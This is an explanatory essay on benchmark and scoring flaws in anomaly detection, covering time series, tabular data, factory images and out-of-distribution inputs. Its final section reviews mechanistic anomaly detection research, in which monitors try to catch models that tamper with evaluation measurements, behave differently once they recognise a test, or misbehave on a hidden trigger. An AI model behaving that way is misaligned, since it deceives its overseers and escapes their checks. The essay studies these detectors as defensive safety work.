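Most papers on anomaly detection in time series tested their methods on a few public datasets, including collections from Yahoo, NASA and the company Numenta. Wu and Keogh plotted the data and concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

Many of the anomalies were too easy to find. Wu and Keogh could pick them out in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with a single line of code, such as one that flagged any unusually large jump between neighbouring values. They tuned the settings to each series, so the code would not reliably detect anomalies in new data. But a complex neural network has little chance to outperform simpler methods on anomalies this obvious.

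Other flaws made good detectors score badly or bad ones score well. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data was labelled anomalous. Many Yahoo anomalies came near the end of a series, so a program that always flagged the last point would often be right. Numenta's record of New York taxi rides labelled five anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events, such as Independence Day, that deserved a label just as much. A detector that flagged those events would have been penalized for false alarms.

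The taxi data also suggest a difficulty that better labels can't fully remove. What counts as an anomaly depends on what the user wants to know. A traffic planner may care about a street protest that a taxi company would rather ignore. Developers also have few labelled anomalies to learn from. *TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos) reports that, even after decades of research, a detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another.

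Many researchers were designing anomaly detectors, but apparently very few were willing to improve the tests. Wu and Keogh asked for datasets, both on social media and by writing to hundreds of research groups that had recently published on anomaly detection, and nobody contributed one. They think there had been more progress on the related task of classifying time series, for which researchers already had a shared archive. They built a similar archive for anomaly detection, with 250 series that each contain exactly one anomaly.

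### How random guesses earned high scores

The usual way of scoring detectors was also flawed. A detector gives every point in a series an anomaly score and flags the points above some threshold. Three quantities then describe how well it did:

precision = anomalous points flagged / all points flagged

recall = anomalous points flagged / all anomalous points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

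F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. From 2018, many researchers calculated it after "point adjustment", which counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any of them. This is sensible in that a single alert may be enough for an engineer to react to a fault. But one lucky flag can add hundreds of true positives, while a false alarm at a single point still adds only one false positive.

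Suppose a series has 10 anomalous stretches of 100 points each and 10,000 normal points, and a program flags 5% of all points at random. It misses every point in a given stretch with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so it "finds" the stretch with probability 99.4%. The table shows the expected result.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points credited | 50 | 994 |
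| Normal points flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

A detector that found six of the ten stretches with no false alarms would score only 0.75 under the same rule. Flagging fewer points raises the random program's F1 further, to about 0.85 when it flags 2.5% of them.

The distortion depends on how long the anomalies last. In Liu and Paparrizos's later, cleaned versions of the datasets, Yahoo's average anomaly lasts 2.5 points, so random flags at a rate of 5% would rarely hit one. The average anomaly in SMD, a popular collection of server data, lasts 113 points, so the same flags would almost always hit one. Progress could look faster on SMD just because its anomalies last longer.

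Researchers used point adjustment for years before its effect became widely known. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* showed in 2022 that random scores could match the state of the art under this rule. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, compared random scores with 32 real detectors, and the random scores ranked 26th. They reported that the rule was still common in deep learning papers.

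The replacements are better, though lucky guesses can still score well on some of them. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them on the 250 series from Wu and Keogh's archive. Under every replacement, a single set of random scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors on at most 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts without skill, this share rose to 98% for a measure that gives credit for flags near an anomaly, but was only 8% for VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and allows some error in timing.

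Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, and some developers have changed how they evaluate detectors. For example, *PaAno* (2026) evaluates its new detector without point adjustment. But researchers still disagree about scoring. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 metrics and attributes the uncertainty about which methods are best largely to flawed evaluation.

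### Old and new detectors on cleaner data

Liu and Paparrizos also built a cleaner benchmark, TSB-AD, with 1,070 series from 40 datasets. They kept 259 of Yahoo's 367 series and 28 of Numenta's 58. Then they ran 40 methods on it, tuning each on series they left out of the final test.

Simple methods did surprisingly well. On series that track one measurement, the top method was Sub-PCA, an old statistical method that learns the main patterns in short windows of data and flags windows that fit them badly. Eight of the top twelve entries were statistical. Neural networks did better on series that track several measurements at once, taking first and second place, but simple networks generally beat more complicated ones.

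TSB-AD may make the task look easier than it is. Liu and Paparrizos split up larger datasets to create more single-measurement series, and kept only those on which at least one existing detector scored well. This filter helped them avoid bad labels, but it may also have removed real anomalies that no current method can find. Unlike Wu and Keogh, they think easy anomalies belong in a benchmark, because sophisticated methods sometimes miss them.

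Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, went further in questioning the value of complex networks. Their detector predicts each value as a weighted sum of the values just before it, and its anomaly score is the squared prediction error:

sₜ = (yₜ − w₀ − w₁yₜ₋₁ − … − w_p yₜ₋ₚ)²

Here yₜ is the value at time t, p is the number of earlier values, and ordinary linear regression sets the weights w. This model matched or beat leading deep detectors with far less computing power. However, the test data included the Yahoo and Numenta collections, which Wu and Keogh had advised researchers to abandon. A simple method may do well on these collections because their anomalies are easy to detect, which is why Yugay and colleagues also call for benchmarks with more complex patterns.

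More recent results make it possible to compare methods from different years on the same data. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026) reports VUS-PR scores, where 100 is perfect, on 16 groups of series from TSB-AD. The table averages them across the 11 groups with a single measurement and the 5 with several.

| Detector | Year | Type | Single measurement | Several measurements |
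|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 2000 | Classical | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Isolation Forest | 2008 | Classical | 22.0 | 11.8 |
| OmniAnomaly | 2019 | Neural | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| USAD | 2020 | Neural | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| TranAD | 2022 | Neural | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| TFMAE | 2024 | Neural | 19.7 | 9.7 |
| Time-RCD | 2026 | Pretrained neural | 50.6 | 26.0 |
| Programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Short statistical programs | 53.9 | 35.2 |

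On single measurements, the neural detectors from 2019 to 2024 did little or no better than a method from 2000, and Sub-PCA beat them all with 32.6. Intense attention during those years therefore brought very little progress by this measure. On several measurements, neural networks brought a large gain by 2019, but none of the later ones in the table improved on it. Only the short statistical program from 2026 scored higher.

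The comparison has some weaknesses. Berghaus took the older detectors' scores from the Time-RCD paper, whose authors had less reason to tune rival methods than their own. The table also covers only a few of the many neural detectors. But the lack of progress it shows agrees with what Liu and Paparrizos found when they tuned every method.

The 2026 results suggest that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Berghaus had Claude Opus 4.8 write and revise a detector about 100 times in an hour, once for each type of series. A program scored every version on artificial anomalies, such as a frozen sensor, so the search needed no real labels. The resulting detector for single measurements describes each short window by how its energy is divided between fast and slow rhythms. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from normal windows:

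d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the list of numbers that describes the window, μ is the average for normal windows, and Σ records how much those numbers vary and how they move together. A window can be anomalous even if each number looks ordinary, as long as the combination is unusual.

Every component of this detector was already well known, and it runs on one processor core without training a neural network, so people could probably have built something similar years earlier. Most of the gain came from choosing the right features to describe each window. When Berghaus kept the distance measure but substituted a standard set of features, the score fell from 53.9 to 28.4.

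An hour of an AI system's time is not always enough. Three other searches, which used weaker models or a different search procedure, did much worse on single measurements. Opus 4.8 may also have learned about these datasets in training. And on *TAB* (2025), a larger benchmark, the old clustering method KMeans still had the highest precision-based scores for single measurements. There is therefore good evidence that better detectors were within reach, but the size of the improvement may differ on other datasets.

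### Tables, factory photographs and unfamiliar inputs

Progress on tabular data has been similarly slow. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compares a new detector with 16 others on 47 datasets from ADBench. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The new detector averaged 0.777, and Isolation Forest, from 2008, came second with 0.762. After 18 years, the new detector closed only about 6% of the gap between Isolation Forest's score and a perfect one.

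None of the 17 detectors was a neural network, so the comparison could miss progress from deep learning. The average also covers very different problems. In one dataset, 39.9% of the messages are spam, which is too common to be an anomaly. *MacrOData* (2026) criticises ADBench for including near-duplicate datasets and too many with fewer than 20 columns, and offers thousands of new datasets. If detecting anomalies in tables turns out to be hard, one reason may be that no single method suits such varied data, but these tests can't distinguish that explanation from poor measurement.

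Factory inspection is the clearest case of rapid improvement on a benchmark. Its main dataset, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 photographs of 15 products. According to *MIAD* (2022), most recent methods grew out of work on this dataset. Leading methods now score close to the maximum. The test set has only about 115 photographs per product, so a few images can determine which of two good methods ranks higher. *Variational Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes the dataset as overused and recommends also testing on newer data.

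Leading methods score much lower on MVTec AD 2, a harder successor from 2025, so factory inspection is far from solved. But as with the new photographs for ImageNet, the earlier progress was real if newer methods still outperform older ones on the harder dataset. Otherwise, much of that progress was specific to the 15 products in the original dataset.

Labels are easier to settle in out-of-distribution detection than in the other branches, because researchers can train a classifier on one set of images, then mix in images from another at test time and know which inputs are unfamiliar. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that the lack of a common benchmark often led to unfair comparisons and inconclusive results. OpenOOD was meant to fix this, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tests methods on several pairs of datasets, including some based on ImageNet.

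It is also easy to measure difficulty circularly in anomaly detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* describes an earlier benchmark that sorted unfamiliar images into levels of difficulty separately for each detector. The easiest level could therefore contain different images for different detectors, so equal scores did not mean equal ability. Testing every detector on the same images avoids this problem. But the number of methods in OpenOOD shows only that many people have worked on the task. Ranking those methods is evidence of progress only if newer ones tend to rank higher.

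### Unusual activity inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. For example, a model might behave well in training because it follows its instructions, and well in a later test because it has recognised the test. The two answers could be identical while the activity inside the model differs. A detector could flag the second case without explaining it, so the goal is more modest than fully understanding the network.

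The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built related benchmarks for detecting when a model tampers with the measurements used to judge it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when models trained to misbehave on a hidden signal were about to do so. Unlike these projects, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a wide range of general anomaly detectors. Johnston and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

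Researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice". When it mentioned one like "Bob", the models were to follow a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gave the right answer. The detectors learned what normal activity looked like from easy Alice questions. They then had to distinguish Alice-type from Bob-type prompts that had harder questions and new names.

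Some detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance between the model's internal activity and its normal activity, the same calculation that Opus 4.8 used for time series. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, or used a second model to break the activity into simpler features. The table shows the average AUC across detectors for some tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
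|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was often no better than chance elsewhere. On three other tasks, Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently in the test questions, so the detectors had no difference to detect. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment, but the detectors still failed on average. The best detector for sentiment reached about 0.75 on each model, but it was picked from many after the test, so its score overstates what a user could expect.

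These results are evidence that some internal anomalies are harder to detect than others, because Johnston and colleagues tried much the same detectors on every task. They also measured difficulty separately, as the separation between the model's activity for Alice and for Bob relative to its overall spread. No detector did well when this separation was very small.

More detectors of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The scores of two quite different methods based on the network's internal activity correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. In time series, a better description of the data nearly doubled the score, but here most descriptions led to the same distinctions. Detectors that estimated each part's effect on the answer were less similar to the rest and occasionally did better than chance where the others failed. Simply combining the two approaches did not improve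 the results.

Changes to the test also affected measured performance in anomaly detection. The original version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well by noticing an unfamiliar name rather than an unusual way of reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues added 30 more names, detection got worse on most tasks, and much worse on some. Anyone comparing the two sets of scores would have seen a decline, although the detectors were the same.

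Johnston and colleagues call their experiments exploratory. They think such detectors may already be useful where a missed anomaly does little harm, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. If this held for stronger models, detection would get harder as the need for it grew, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

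Far less work has gone into this branch than into time series or image classification, so its slow start is weak evidence of how it would respond to more funding. Researchers could test this cheaply with a search like Berghaus's, giving AI agents the same number of hours on each quirky task and checking their detectors on models and quirks the agents had never seen. If the agents improved detection on sentiment as well as arithmetic, neglect would be the better explanation for the current results, while improvement on arithmetic alone would strengthen the case for difficulty. Without unseen quirks in the test, the agents might succeed with detectors that only recognise Bob.
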